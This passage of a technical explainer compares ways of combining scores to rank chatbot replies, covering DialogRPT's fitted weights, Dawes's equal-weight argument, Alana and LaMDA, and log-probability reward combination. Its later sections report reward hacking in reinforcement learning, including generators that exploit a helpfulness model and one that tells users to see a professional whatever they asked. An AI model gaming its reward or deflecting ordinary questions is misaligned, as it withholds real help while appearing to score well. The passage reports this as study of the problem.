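| It's super useful and more and more powerful! | 0.348 | 3 | 0.171 | 4 |
| Can anyone recommend a nice review paper? | 0.258 | 4 | 0.527 | 2 |
| Me too! | 0.175 | 5 | 0.082 | 5 |

The textbook offer wins by a wide margin with the fitted weights but comes third with equal ones. Width and Depth both measure how many answers a reply attracts, so equal weights assign two thirds of the total to answers, which favours the two questions. If Gao and colleagues had added a fourth measure that also counted answers, equal weights would have favoured questions even more.

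Changing one weight at a time shows how much a result depends on that weight. Here, only Width's weight changes, while Updown and Depth keep their fitted weights of 1.0 and 0.48.

| Width's weight | Top reply |
|---|---|
| Above 1.87 | Can anyone recommend a nice review paper? |
| 0.39 to 1.87 | Can you tell me how it works? |
| −1.64 to 0.39 | Here's a free textbook (URL) in case anyone needs it. |
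| −8.7 to −1.64 | It's super useful and more and more powerful! |
| Below −8.7 | Me too! |

Each reply ranks first at some weight. But the fitted weight of −0.50 is well inside the range where the textbook offer ranks first, so a moderate error in the fit would not change the top reply. Switching from fitted to equal weights is a much larger change, and it reverses the weight's sign.

If all the weights were positive, neither "Me too!" nor "It's super useful and more and more powerful!" could rank first, because the textbook offer scores higher than both on all three measures. This is no longer guaranteed if Width has a strongly negative weight, because a reply then scores higher for attracting fewer answers.

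Human-likeness scores could still change which reply ranks first. Microsoft Research reports a score of 0.754 for "Can you tell me how it works?" from the model trained on random replies, which lowers that reply's fitted total to 0.27. The textbook offer would stay ahead if its human-likeness score were above 0.42.

### The negative weight on Width

Gao and colleagues interpret the fitted weights to mean that people prefer replies that are likely to get upvotes and prolong a conversation, and that do not address too broad an audience. They use the last preference to explain Width's negative weight.

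Some of their other results support this. They found that Reddit comments with many direct answers tend to contain words like "anyone", "guys" and "everyone", which suit a forum because they address a crowd. The judges were choosing a reply to send to or receive from one person, so a reply written for a crowd might well have seemed out of place.

However, a fitted weight describes what happens when one score changes while the others stay the same. The negative weight means that, among replies with equal Depth and Updown scores, people tended to choose the one with the lower Width score. It does not mean they tended to reject high-Width replies in general.

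The distinction is important here because Width and Depth are so closely related, with a rank correlation of 0.86 on Reddit. Ordinary linear regression shows how a negative weight can arise. With two predictors, both rescaled to the same average and spread, the fitted weight on Width is

weight on Width = (r_W − r_D × r_WD) / (1 − r_WD²)

where r_W and r_D are the correlations of Width and Depth with human preference, and r_WD is their correlation with each other. Suppose that r_W is 0.10 and r_D is 0.20, so people mildly prefer replies with more of either. If r_WD is 0.86, Width gets a weight of −0.28 and Depth gets 0.44. Width's weight is negative whenever r_W is less than 0.86 times r_D, even if people like Width. (Gao and colleagues do not describe their fitting method, and they also had Updown in the model, so this illustrates the mechanism and does not reconstruct their fit.)

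The two fitted weights are almost equal and opposite, which makes them easier to understand together:

0.48 × Depth − 0.50 × Width = 0.48 × (Depth − Width) − 0.02 × Width

The formula favors replies with a high value of Depth minus Width, meaning those more likely to start one long exchange than many short ones. This is close to what Gao and colleagues say about prolonging a conversation. But a reply gets almost no credit simply for attracting answers, so reading either weight without the other would be misleading.

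Closely correlated scores also make the individual weights uncertain. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University describe the extreme case, in which one predictor is an exact multiple of another. Any change in one weight can then be offset by changing the other, leaving the predictions the same. At a correlation of 0.86, one pair of weights does fit the data best, but the standard errors of both weights are nearly twice what they would be if the scores were uncorrelated.

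The models' Width and Depth scores may be even more closely related than the actual Width and Depth of Reddit comments, because luck affects how many answers a comment gets and the scores leave out most of that luck. The Width model picks the reply with more Depth almost as often as the Depth model does, and the two scores have a correlation of 0.96 across the five replies above. Gao and colleagues give no standard errors for the weights, so the sign of Width's weight may not be reliable.

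The fit also left out the human-likeness factor. The popularity models can partly tell DialoGPT's replies from human ones, so part of each score's weight may reflect how well it stands in for human-likeness, and a fit that included the factor could give different weights. The weighted sum also predicts only 63% of choices, which is a weak basis for conclusions about what people want.

### The weights in the released version

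Sample output in Microsoft Research's code release suggests that the public version of DialogRPT uses the fitted weights. The output covers five replies to two messages and gives the following averages for the best replies.

| Score | Average |
|---|---|
| Human-likeness, against random replies | 0.928 |
| Human-likeness, against machine-written replies | 0.575 |
| Updown | 0.409 |
| Depth | 0.304 |
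| Width | 0.225 |
| Final | 0.339 |

The mean of the two human-likeness scores is 0.752. With the fitted weights, the weighted sum of the preference scores is 0.442, and dividing it by the sum of the weights, 0.98, gives a weighted mean of 0.451. Multiplying 0.752 by 0.451 gives 0.339, which matches the printed value.

The match doesn't prove that the fitted weights are correct, because the printed figures are averages over two messages, and a product of averages usually differs a little from an average of products. For all five replies together, the same calculation gives 0.198, while the printed value is 0.206. Other weights close to the fitted ones would match about as well. But the weights can't all be one third, because that would give a mean popularity score of 0.313, and multiplying by a human-likeness score of at most 1 can't raise that to 0.339.

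If the calculation is right, the release also weights the two human-likeness scores equally. Averaging them is less strict than multiplying them. Microsoft Research's *DialogRPT-human-vs-machine*, the model card for the machine-text detector, lists a score of 0.000 for "I'm not sure if it's a good idea." as a reply to "I love NLP!". If the other human-likeness model gave that reply 0.80, the average would be 0.40, and the reply would keep half the total score it would get without the detector. Multiplying the two scores would reduce its total to zero.

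The scores have changed since the paper. Microsoft Research's *DialogRPT-depth* now gives the reply "Can anyone recommend a nice review paper?" 0.724, up from 0.562 in the paper, and Microsoft's *DialogRPT-width* gives it 0.701, up from 0.687. Combined with the paper's Updown score, these raise the reply's total from 0.258 to 0.329 under the fitted weights and from 0.527 to 0.586 under equal weights. The equal-weight total would put the reply first if the other replies kept their published scores, though they may not have. A new version of a scoring model can change a ranking as much as a new weight can, and weights fitted to one version may not suit the next.

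### The case that weights matter little

Some psychologists who studied the choice of weights concluded that it hardly matters. Robyn Dawes's 1979 paper, *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared formulas with fitted weights to formulas with equal ones. One example used test scores, grades and the selectivity of each student's college to predict how professors would later rate 111 graduate students. Equal weights gave a correlation of 0.48 with the ratings. Fitted weights, tested on students not used in the fitting, gave 0.38, and the admissions committee's judgements gave 0.19.

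Equal weights can do better than fitted ones partly because fitted weights reflect chance patterns in the sample. Dawes suggests that fitting needs 15 or 20 observations per predictor before it does better than equal weights. In his largest example, with 861 psychiatric patients and 11 test scores, fitted weights did do better, with a correlation of 0.46 against 0.34 for equal weights. DialogRPT has 1,000 pairs for three weights, or more than 300 per weight, so this argument for equal weights does not apply to it.

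The other reason would hold even with unlimited data. Dawes says the problem has a "flat maximum", meaning that moving some way from the best weights barely changes the result. If X and Y are unrelated scores with the same spread, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.80. In Dawes's examples, random weights with the right signs worked about as well on average as weights inferred from experts' judgements.

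*Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (Wainer, 1976) estimates how much accuracy equal weights lose. It assumes uncorrelated predictors, all rescaled to the same average and spread, with true weights spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75. If every weight is set to 0.5, the loss from each predictor is the square of the error in its weight. Wainer gives the average loss as 1/96 of the outcome's variance per predictor, but his integral leaves out the density of the even distribution, and the correct figure is 1/48. For three predictors, the loss is about 6% of the variance instead of 3%, which is still modest.

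In Dawes's view, "the whole trick is to know what variables to look at" and then how to add. DialogRPT's results fit this view well, since including human-likeness mattered far more than how the researchers set the popularity weights. Dawes also cites an experiment in which the true value of each item came from multiplying its attributes in pairs and adding the products. An equal-weight sum of the attributes still had a correlation of 0.97 with the true value. Adding human-likeness to DialogRPT's popularity scores might likewise have worked nearly as well as multiplying them.

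### When the weights do matter

These results depend on conditions that a ranker for chatbot replies may not meet. Dawes and Wainer both require scores to be standardised before they are added, and Dawes calls adding incomparable scores without this step "nonsensical". DialogRPT's popularity scores all lie between 0 and 1, but their spreads can differ by a factor of two, as they do across the five replies.

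The direction of each score must also be right. Wainer advises discarding any predictor whose direction is unknown, and DialogRPT's Width arguably belongs in that group. Across the five replies, the totals from fitted weights and from equal weights have a correlation of only 0.40. Changing Width's fitted weight from −0.50 to +0.50, without changing the other two, raises the correlation to 0.98, so nearly all of the disagreement comes from the sign of Width's weight.

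If a predictor has a large negative weight, Wainer recommends reversing it, so that high values become low ones, and fitting again. If the problem persists, he recommends looking for a *suppression effect*, in which one predictor helps mainly by cancelling an unwanted part of another. Width may be doing this to Depth. Reversing Width would make its weight positive, but it would then have a correlation of about −0.86 with Depth, and Wainer's argument also requires predictors to correlate positively with each other.

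Negative correlations weaken the flat maximum even when every weight is positive. If r is the correlation between X and Y, the correlation between X + 2Y and 2X + Y is (4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r), which falls as r falls.

| Correlation between the two scores | Correlation between the two totals |
|---|---|
| 0.86 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0.80 |
| −0.5 | 0.50 |
| −0.8 | 0 |

When two criteria conflict strongly, two developers who disagree only about which one should get double weight can get unrelated rankings. Human-likeness and popularity could conflict this way for a generator that writes either casual small talk or polished advice.

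Selection can create such a conflict where none existed. Dawes points out that predictors tend to correlate negatively among students already admitted to a university, since someone admitted with poor grades usually had something else in their favour. Likewise, if a filter keeps only replies with a high combined score, the less human-like replies it keeps will tend to be the more popular ones. A second ranker applied to the remaining replies is therefore more sensitive to its weights than the first.

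A ranker also sends only one reply, whereas a correlation describes agreement over all of them. If the scores follow a normal distribution and two totals have a correlation of 0.80, the better of two candidates will differ between the totals about 20% of the time, and the top reply will differ more often in a larger set. These disagreements matter less than their frequency suggests, because choosing by one total still brings, on average, 80% of the improvement in the second total that choosing by the second would bring.

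The effect of a disagreement over weights also depends on the candidates. Dawes describes how the Denver police chose a new bullet in the 1970s, when policymakers could not agree on how to weigh stopping power against the risk of injury. All but eight bullets were worse than some other bullet on both counts, so one of those eight would have ranked first under any sensible weights. The bullet that ranked first under equal weights was better on both counts than the one then in use.

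A generator's candidates come with no such guarantee. One of them may score very high on a single criterion because the scoring model has made a mistake, as with the string of exclamation marks and swear words that ATT rated far above human replies. Because no other reply scores higher on that criterion, a large enough weight on it will rank the mistakenly scored reply first. Correlations measured on ordinary replies don't reveal this risk.

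## Alana and LaMDA: weights chosen by the builders

Gao and colleagues fitted DialogRPT's popularity weights to people's choices, but many developers have set weights by judgement or trial instead. Two well-documented examples are Alana, a 2017 chatbot from Heriot-Watt University, and LaMDA, a conversational model that Google described in 2022. Both used a weighted sum to choose among candidate replies, but made some decisions without it. Developers have largely stopped relying on rankers of this kind.

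### Alana's formula

Alana came third in the first Alexa Prize, a contest in which owners of Amazon's Echo speakers talked to university chatbots. After each conversation, Amazon asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how much they would like to speak with the same bot again. Alana's candidate replies came from a collection of small bots for news, weather, quizzes and so on.

*An Ensemble Model with Ranking for Social Dialogue* (Papaioannou, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2017) describes how Alana chose a reply. A filter first removed profanity, one-word replies and repeated news items. If the quiz, fact, weather, persona or question-answering bot had a reply, Alana sent it without scoring it. Its next choice was a news reply that continued the current story. The ranker handled only the remaining replies, which seem to have been news items on new subjects and replies from a bot modelled on ELIZA, the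 1960s chat program.

The hand-engineered ranker used this formula:

score = 3 × named entities + 0.25 × noun phrases − 0.25 × topic divergence + 0.25 × (turn₀ + turn₁ + turn₂)

Each of the three turn terms is a weighted sum of six more features, calculated for one recent turn of the conversation. The last column of the table shows each feature's total weight if the feature has the same value in all three terms.

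| Feature of the reply | Weight as written | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| Shares a named entity, such as a person, with the user's message | 3 | 3 |
| Shares a noun phrase with the user's message | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Differs in topic from the user's message | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Repeats the wording of Alana's earlier turns | −3 | −2.25 |
| Repeats the meaning of Alana's earlier turns | −0.2 | −0.15 |
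| Resembles dull phrases such as "I don't know" | −0.24 | −0.18 |
| Asks a question | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Is close in meaning to the user's message | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| Has a positive tone | 0.1 | 0.075 |

The team rewarded questions to encourage the user to keep talking, much as DialogRPT's Depth score does. But mentioning the right name carries 20 times the weight of asking a question. If every feature runs from 0 to 1, a reply that Alana had already given three times in a row would lose 2.4 points for repetition but gain 3 for naming the singer the user had just mentioned. The separate filter for repeated news items presumably caught the worst of these cases.

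Papaioannou and colleagues say they wanted to promote replies on the same topic. That goal explains a large weight on named entities, but not the specific value of 3, and they don't report trying other values.

### From a rating to a label

The team also trained a linear classifier to rank replies. They trained the first version on film scripts, Twitter and chatbot logs, using real replies as good examples and random ones as bad. Microsoft later trained DialogRPT's human-likeness model in a similar way. The method worked poorly in Alana because the classifier only learned to rank replies higher when they resembled its training data.

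The team then retrained it on Alana's own conversations. Users had rated whole conversations, so the team labelled every reply +1 if its conversation was rated 4 or 5, and −1 if it was rated 1 or 2.

*Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* (Shalyminov, Dušek and Lemon, 2018), a follow-up by members of the same team, illustrates the labelling with a conversation rated 2. When the user chose music as a topic, Alana asked who their favourite singer was. When the user later mentioned cooking, Alana replied that Americans eat 18 acres of pizza a day. Both replies get the same bad label, although the first was sensible.

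The researchers assume that most replies in a good conversation are good, so errors should average out over many conversations. That holds for random errors, but if people who ask about the news tend to rate more harshly, the classifier will learn to give news replies lower scores however good they are. The labels were also scarce, since users rated fewer than half of the conversations.

The classifier trained on 60,000 examples from one month and predicted the labels of 7,000 later ones with 69.4% accuracy. That figure is hard to interpret because Papaioannou and colleagues don't say what share of the later examples were labeled "good". If it was 65%, always guessing "good" would have been nearly as accurate.

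Accuracy can also come from features that can't rank replies on their own. The classifier used words from the preceding conversation as well as from the reply, and an angry message from the user is a good predictor of a low rating. But every candidate answers the same message, so those words affect the order only in combination with features of the reply, such as its wording or the bot that wrote it.

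### Which ranker did better

Alana's users gave an average rating of 3.26 over 191 conversations with the hand-engineered ranker and 3.28 over 272 with the trained one. Papaioannou and colleagues take this as evidence that training on feedback improves the system, but the difference is far too small to support that. If ratings have a standard deviation of at least 1, the standard error of the difference is at least 0.09. Reliably detecting a true difference of 0.02 would take around 40,000 ratings for each ranker. By comparison, the team's longer paper, *Alana* (Papaioannou, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2017), reports an average of 3.12 for the whole semi-final period and 3.3 for its last week.

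Shalyminov and colleagues later ran a much larger test on recorded conversations. They collected 24,982 replies that users had praised in their next message, with phrases such as "that's pretty cool", and paired each with a random reply from elsewhere in the data. A good ranker should put the praised reply first, which random guessing would do half the time.

| Ranker | Share of pairs ranked correctly |
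|---|---|
| Hand-engineered formula | 0.478 |
| Linear, trained on conversation length | 0.742 |
| Linear, trained on ratings | 0.773 |
| Neural, trained on conversation length | 0.824 |
| Neural, trained on ratings | 0.847 |

The hand-engineered formula did slightly worse than guessing, which is surprising because it rewards staying on topic, and random replies are usually off topic. This may be because people often praise jokes and fun facts, which need not mention anything the user said. The trained rankers' input also included which bot had written each reply, so they could have learned which bots tend to get praise.

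This test shows that hand-set weights can be bad, which the live comparison could not show. However, the linear ranker here was trained on 500,000 examples, so it is not the one Alana's users rated. A random reply is also easier to reject than a real competing one. In live use, the priority list determined many of the replies, so even a much better ranker might have had little effect on ratings.

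The rankers trained on length did nearly as well as those trained on ratings, and with up to a million examples the neural ranker reached 0.87. Length is free to collect, but it's a questionable measure of quality. It correlated with the number of positive user comments (0.67) but also with the number of negative ones (0.49), probably in part because long conversations contain more comments of every kind. The researchers had to remove the longest conversations, some of which were long only because users kept repeating themselves.

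### LaMDA's three quality scores

LaMDA used a single large language model both to write candidate replies and to score them. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) trained the model to predict how people would label a reply on several qualities. After writing a candidate, the model estimated the probability of a "yes" label for each quality.

The labels came from crowdworkers who rated LaMDA's replies in 6,400 conversations. Five people judged each reply, and it counted as having a quality if at least three said it did.

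- *Sensible* means that the reply makes sense in context. The instructions told the crowdworkers to answer no if anything seemed confusing, illogical, out of context or factually wrong.
- *Specific* means that the reply would not fit dozens of other conversations. "Me too" is not a specific reply to "I love Eurovision".
- *Interesting* means that the reply is likely to catch someone's attention or arouse curiosity, or that it is witty, insightful or unexpected.

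LaMDA first discarded candidates whose safety score fell below a threshold. It then ranked the rest by

score = 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

Sensibleness and specificity come from earlier Google work on measuring how human-like a chatbot is, while interestingness is closer to a preference score. The formula therefore gives human-likeness four fifths of the total weight. Thoppilan and colleagues justify the weight of 3 only by saying that it "was found to work well for all metrics", and they report no results for other values.

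### What the 3 means

A reply could count as specific only if a crowdworker had called it sensible, and as interesting only if it was also specific. This leaves four possible outcomes, which the formula scores at 0, 3, 4 and 5 points. Any positive weights would put these outcomes in the same order, so if the model predicted the crowdworkers' labels perfectly, changing the weight of 3 to 1 or 6 would not change the ranking.

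The weight on sensibleness in LaMDA's formula sets how much risk of nonsense the developer will accept for a livelier reply. It matters only because the model is unsure. Suppose one candidate is certain to be sensible but bland, and another will either have all three qualities or be nonsense. The bland reply gets 3 points. The risky one gets 5 points times its chance of success, so it wins if that chance is above 60%. With equal weights the threshold would be 33%, and with a weight of 6 on sensibleness it would be 75%.

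The same thing happens with less extreme candidates (these scores are invented).

| Reply | P(sensible) | P(specific) | P(interesting) | Total at 3:1:1 | Total at 6:1:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bland | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 5.7 |
| Lively | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

The bland reply takes the lead once the weight on sensibleness goes above 4.

Thoppilan and colleagues define overall quality as the simple average of the three labels, so their ranker uses different weights from their measure of success. If the predicted probabilities were accurate, equal weights would give the highest average. The weight of 3 on sensibleness may compensate for errors in the predictions, or the team may have wanted to avoid nonsense even at the expense of a lower average.

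### What fine-tuning and filtering achieved

Crowdworkers judged replies from the largest model at three stages. The middle column shows the model with the safety threshold, the quality ranking and further training of the generator. Full LaMDA is also trained to look facts up. The figures are percentages of all replies, except in the last row, which covers only replies that make factual claims.

| Quality | Original model | With quality and safety fine-tuning | Full LaMDA |
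|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 80.2 | 92.8 | 92.3 |
| Specific | 49.8 | 77.1 | 79.0 |
| Interesting | 15.8 | 23.2 | 25.7 |
| Safe | 88.0 | 94.6 | 95.2 |
| Backed by a known source | 57.9 | 67.9 | 73.2 |

Specificity improved most. Interestingness, which is nested within specificity, also rose, but only because more replies were specific. The share of specific replies that were interesting went from 32% in the original model to 30% after the quality and safety fine-tuning.

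Fine-tuning improved safety far more than increasing the model's size did. The smallest fine-tuned model, with 2 billion parameters, gave safe replies 93.8% of the time, compared with 88.0% for the original 137-billion-parameter model. Crowdworkers wrote many of the test prompts to provoke unsafe replies, so both rates would probably be higher in ordinary use.

These results don't isolate the effect of the ranker, because the team also used the quality and safety scores to select 800,000 turns from 2.5 million turns of existing dialogue, then trained the generator on the selected turns. The original model also chose among candidates, generating 16 and picking one by its probability and length. The gains could come mostly from better candidates, mostly from better choices among them, or from both.

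### A threshold or a large weight

LaMDA's developers could have added safety to the weighted sum with a large weight. Suppose that the cut-off is a safety score of 0.80, and consider two candidates:

- a plain reply with a safety score of 0.95 and a quality total of 2.5
- a lively reply with a safety score of 0.78 and a quality total of 4.5

The threshold discards the lively reply. With a weight of 10 on safety instead, the lively reply wins by 12.3 to 12.0. A weight above about 11.8 would make the plain reply win, but no weight works in every case, because a reply just below the 0.80 threshold can still outscore one just above it if its quality is slightly higher.

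A very large weight on safety also distorts choices among replies that are all clearly safe. With a weight of 100, raising the safety score from 0.97 to 0.99 adds 2 points, as much as the difference in quality between the plain reply and the lively one. The ranker would tend to pick the most cautious reply. A threshold avoids this because safety no longer affects the ranking once a reply has passed.

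That is also its main weakness. If lively replies tend to be riskier, the top-ranked reply will often be one that barely passed, and a small overestimate by the safety model is enough to let an unsafe reply through. An underestimate can exclude a good reply. If the model scores an excellent reply at 0.79 instead of 0.82, the reply is rejected, whereas with a weight of 10 the same error would lower its total score by only 0.3 points. Developers could reduce the first problem by keeping the threshold and also giving safety a moderate weight when ranking the replies that pass.

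Even with the filter, about one in 18 of LaMDA's replies to the test prompts was unsafe after the quality and safety fine-tuning. LaMDA's score also merges many kinds of harm, from slurs to financial advice. Thoppilan and colleagues call this a key limitation because it leaves little room to weight the harms differently. They don't give their cut-off, but they suggest it could vary by application.

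Unlike a weighted sum, which always ranks some reply first, a threshold can also reject every candidate, so a developer who uses one needs a fallback. Alana told the user a random fun fact when none of its bots had a usable reply.

### What replaced these rankers

Alana's team soon replaced its hand-engineered formula with a linear classifier, and by the contest's finals in late 2017 it had replaced that with a neural ranker trained on more ratings. MILABot, another entrant, used a ranker trained by reinforcement learning on conversation ratings, according to *Conversational AI* (2018), Amazon's overview of the contest.

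The candidate replies also changed. *Neural Generation Meets Real People*, a paper on a later Alexa Prize entry, reports that none of the top three bots in the previous contest had used neural generation. Its own team found the language model GPT-2 to be a key tool. Once one model could write a fitting reply to almost anything, developers had less need to choose between a news bot and a weather bot.

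LaMDA still ranked its candidate replies, but its developers also used the scores to select dialogue for training the generator. Developers of chat assistants now usually train their models on such scores, through reinforcement learning or DPO.

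## Helpfulness and harmlessness: adding log-probabilities instead of raw scores

Developers of chat assistants usually want replies to be both helpful and harmless, but these goals can conflict. A detailed answer about household chemicals may help one person and endanger another. A common approach is to train a reward model for each quality and add their raw outputs. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) proposed converting each output to a probability and adding the logarithms. This is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so their method is a more careful version of DialogRPT's product.

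### How a high score can outweigh a failure

Like the outputs of DialogRPT's models, the raw output h of a reward model trained on pairs has no fixed zero. This doesn't matter when raw outputs are summed, because adding a constant to h leaves the order of the replies unchanged. But h also has no upper limit, so a high enough helpfulness score can make up for any degree of harm.

Differences in spread between scores distort a ranker's weighted sum. *MO-GRPO* (2025) found that they also bias GRPO training towards whichever reward varies most. The paper proposes rescaling each reward, which evens out their influence, but a harmful reply can still get a high total if it is extremely helpful.

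### From raw scores to a probability

Wang and colleagues' method has three steps:

1. For each criterion, choose a reference reply to the same prompt that is good enough, and subtract its h from the h of the reply being scored.
2. Apply the sigmoid σ. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the result is the probability that people would prefer the reply to the reference on that criterion.
3. Take the logarithm of each probability and add the logarithms.

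For two criteria, this gives

reward = log σ(h₁ − reference₁) + log σ(h₂ − reference₂)

The researchers call a reply "good" on a criterion if people would prefer it to the reference. A sum of logs is the log of a product, so the reward is the log of P(good on criterion 1) × P(good on criterion 2). Subtracting the reference's score also removes the arbitrary constant that could change which reply ranks first in DialogRPT's formula.

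The table compares two invented replies. X is very helpful but harmful, and Y is slightly better than the reference on both criteria.

| Reply | Helpfulness h minus reference | Harmlessness h minus reference | Raw sum | Product of probabilities | Sum of logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | −4 | 2 | 0.998 × 0.018 = 0.018 | −4.02 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.622 × 0.622 = 0.387 | −0.95 |

X has the higher raw sum, but Y has the higher transformed sum. Making X more helpful would not put it ahead on the transformed sum, because a probability cannot exceed 1, so X's product cannot exceed 0.018.

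The product equals the chance that a reply is both helpful and harmless only if the two judgements are independent. Wang and colleagues assume that they are, for a given prompt and reply. Helpful replies could still be more harmful on average, because the assumption concerns judgements of one fixed reply. But the assumption could fail if, for example, people who dislike a reply's tone mark it down on both criteria. If a reply has a 45% chance of being good on each criterion, its chance of being good on both could be anywhere from 0 to 45%. Under independence, it is about 20%. The true figure can't be calculated from separate reward models, because each was trained on only one criterion.

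### Why the logarithm matters in training

For best-of-n, the logarithm makes no difference, since the product and its logarithm put replies in the same order. It matters in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength β. In theory, the ideal generator then gives each reply a probability proportional to

starting probability × e^(reward / β)

If β is 1 and the reward is the log of a probability, the exponential cancels the logarithm. The trained generator then produces the same mix of replies as sampling from the starting generator and keeping only the replies that people judge good on every criterion. Other values of β make this selection stricter or looser. A sum of raw scores can't be interpreted this way.

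The logarithm also keeps training from strongly favoring tiny improvements. Wang and colleagues consider two replies that people would prefer to the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. With β at 1, training on raw outputs multiplies the second reply's probability relative to the first by about 10, while training on the transformed reward multiplies it by only 1.01. A reward model probably can't tell such replies apart reliably, so the larger adjustment would mostly amplify noise.

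The formula in effect gives each criterion a weight that depends on the reply. When h rises slightly, log σ(h − reference) rises at a rate of 1 − P, where P is the probability that the reply is good on that criterion. If a reply has a probability of 0.9 for harmlessness and 0.5 for helpfulness, a small rise in h for helpfulness adds five times as much to the reward as the same rise for harmlessness. Training therefore concentrates on the criterion a reply does worst on.

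### Trade-offs that a weighted sum cannot select

Suppose the candidates are two one-sided replies and a balanced one, with these probabilities of being good.

| Reply | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Equal-weight average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.2025 |

The product of these probabilities ranks C first, but no weighted sum of them can unless a weight is negative. With weights w₁ and w₂, C's total is 0.45 × (w₁ + w₂), while the totals of A and B average 0.50 × (w₁ + w₂). At least one of them must therefore beat C, so a developer who wants the balanced reply won't get it by trying more weights.

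Reply C is *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other candidate is better on one criterion without being worse on another. If the three replies are points on a graph, choosing the highest weighted sum is like moving a straight line towards the origin until it touches a point. C lies below the segment joining A and B, so the moving line always touches A or B first. The survey *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025) gives this failure to select points like C as the main limitation of weighted sums.

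Replies with the same product of scores lie on a curve instead of a straight line, so ranking by the product reaches further into the dent. It still cannot reach every point. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) notes this limit for a similar formula in statistics. The next table shows how high a balanced reply must score on both criteria to beat A and B.

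| Rule | Score needed on both criteria |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Above 0.50 |
| Product | Above 0.30 |
| Minimum | Above 0.10 |

Raising the two probabilities to different powers before multiplying them doesn't lower the 0.30. The minimum is a special case of the *Tchebycheff* rule, which ranks each option by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal and can reach any Pareto-optimal point. But the survey warns that the rule's sharp corners slow down training, and Li and colleagues found that the minimum can also fail in training.

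These differences matter only if no candidate is best on both objectives. *Harmony Harness* (2026), which searches for better software to run AI agents, found two competing options in its early rounds on one benchmark. By the last round, one option was best on both objectives, so any sensible rule would have chosen it.

Whether C is the right choice depends on what the developer wants. A simple average ranks replies by the expected number of criteria they satisfy, which is 1.0 for A and 0.9 for C. The product ranks them by the probability of satisfying both, which suits an assistant that must be both helpful and harmless. If satisfying either criterion were enough, A would be better, with a 91% chance of success against 70% for C.

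### The experiment

Wang and colleagues tested their method on two public datasets from the AI company Anthropic, with about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. They used half of each to train a reward model with 220 million parameters. The generator was a small version of Google's PaLM 2, which they had first trained on the preferred replies in the helpfulness data.

The researchers compared the two ways of combining scores in best-of-n, with up to 191 candidates, and in reinforcement learning, with a range of KL penalties. For the baseline, a weighted sum of raw outputs, they tried helpfulness weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and reported the best, which were 0.5 for best-of-n and 0.6 for reinforcement learning.

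A reply counted as a win if it scored above the starting generator's median reply on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The judge was a larger model trained on the same human comparisons. The transformed sum won more often than the best weighted sum in both settings. Wang and colleagues plot the combined win rates as curves and do not list the values.

The best-of-n result mostly separates the two advantages claimed for the method. Even with 191 candidates, the KL divergence from the starting generator is only about 4.3, which leaves little room for reward hacking, so the researchers attribute the best-of-n improvement mainly to choosing replies that do well on both criteria. The transformed sum did choose replies with more balanced scores, while the weighted sum often chose replies that scored much higher on one criterion than the other.

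In reinforcement learning, the gap grew much larger as the generator moved further from its starting point, because the baseline's win rate fell. Training pushed the baseline generator toward very high harmlessness scores even though harmlessness had the smaller weight, and the generator exploited the helpfulness model more heavily to keep its helpfulness score high too.

The researchers found more specific signs of reward hacking when they trained on one criterion at a time. When the reward was the raw helpfulness score, the generator wrote more of its replies as lists, and when it was the raw harmlessness score, the generator increasingly told people to consult a therapist, doctor or other professional, regardless of what they had asked. The transformation substantially reduced both patterns.

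The researchers' measure of success somewhat favours their method. In best-of-n, they used the starting generator's median scores as the references, and a win meant beating those same medians on both criteria. The transformed sum therefore optimised almost directly for wins, unlike the weighted sum. The judge may also share some of the reward models' mistakes, because it was trained on the same comparisons. The researchers did not ask people to judge the combined results.

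### The reference reply is a hidden weight

Wang and colleagues add the transformed scores without weights because they see no clear way to interpret weights. But they acknowledge that the choice of reference has an effect similar to weighting. If a developer lowers the reference for one criterion, replies pass it more easily, and training puts more emphasis on the other.

A second invented pair of replies, P and Q, shows how this can change a ranking. Measured from the median reply, P's h is 2 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and Q's is 0.5 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness.

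| Helpfulness reference | Product for P | Product for Q |
|---|---|---|
| Median reply | 0.440 | 0.455 |
| Median plus 1 | 0.366 | 0.276 |

Q wins narrowly with the median as the reference, but P wins clearly with the stricter reference, even though the reward models and replies are the same.

The researchers changed their references between experiments. For harmlessness alone, they used variations on "I can't answer that". For helpfulness alone, they sampled 64 replies to each prompt and estimated the score that 85% of such replies would fall below. When they combined the two in reinforcement learning, they lowered this to 75% to match the slightly higher weight on helpfulness in the best baseline. They write that these choices are probably not optimal. An earlier workshop paper, *Reward Model Aggregation* by Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, also stressed that proper reference values matter.

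In a test on helpfulness alone, applying the log-sigmoid without first subtracting a reference gave worse results than using raw outputs. Subtracting a reference without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected, because it changes every reply's reward for a given prompt by the same amount.

### Later tests and alternatives

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested the log-sigmoid method with a single reward and found that it did not prevent reward hacking. They trained Google's Gemma2-2B and had another language model compare its replies with those of the starting model, correcting for length. A win rate of 50% for the trained model means no change from the starting model.

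| Reward used in training | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Raw output | 0.1 |
| Log-sigmoid after subtracting a reference | 47.6 |
| Sigmoid after subtracting references, without the logarithm | 70.8 |

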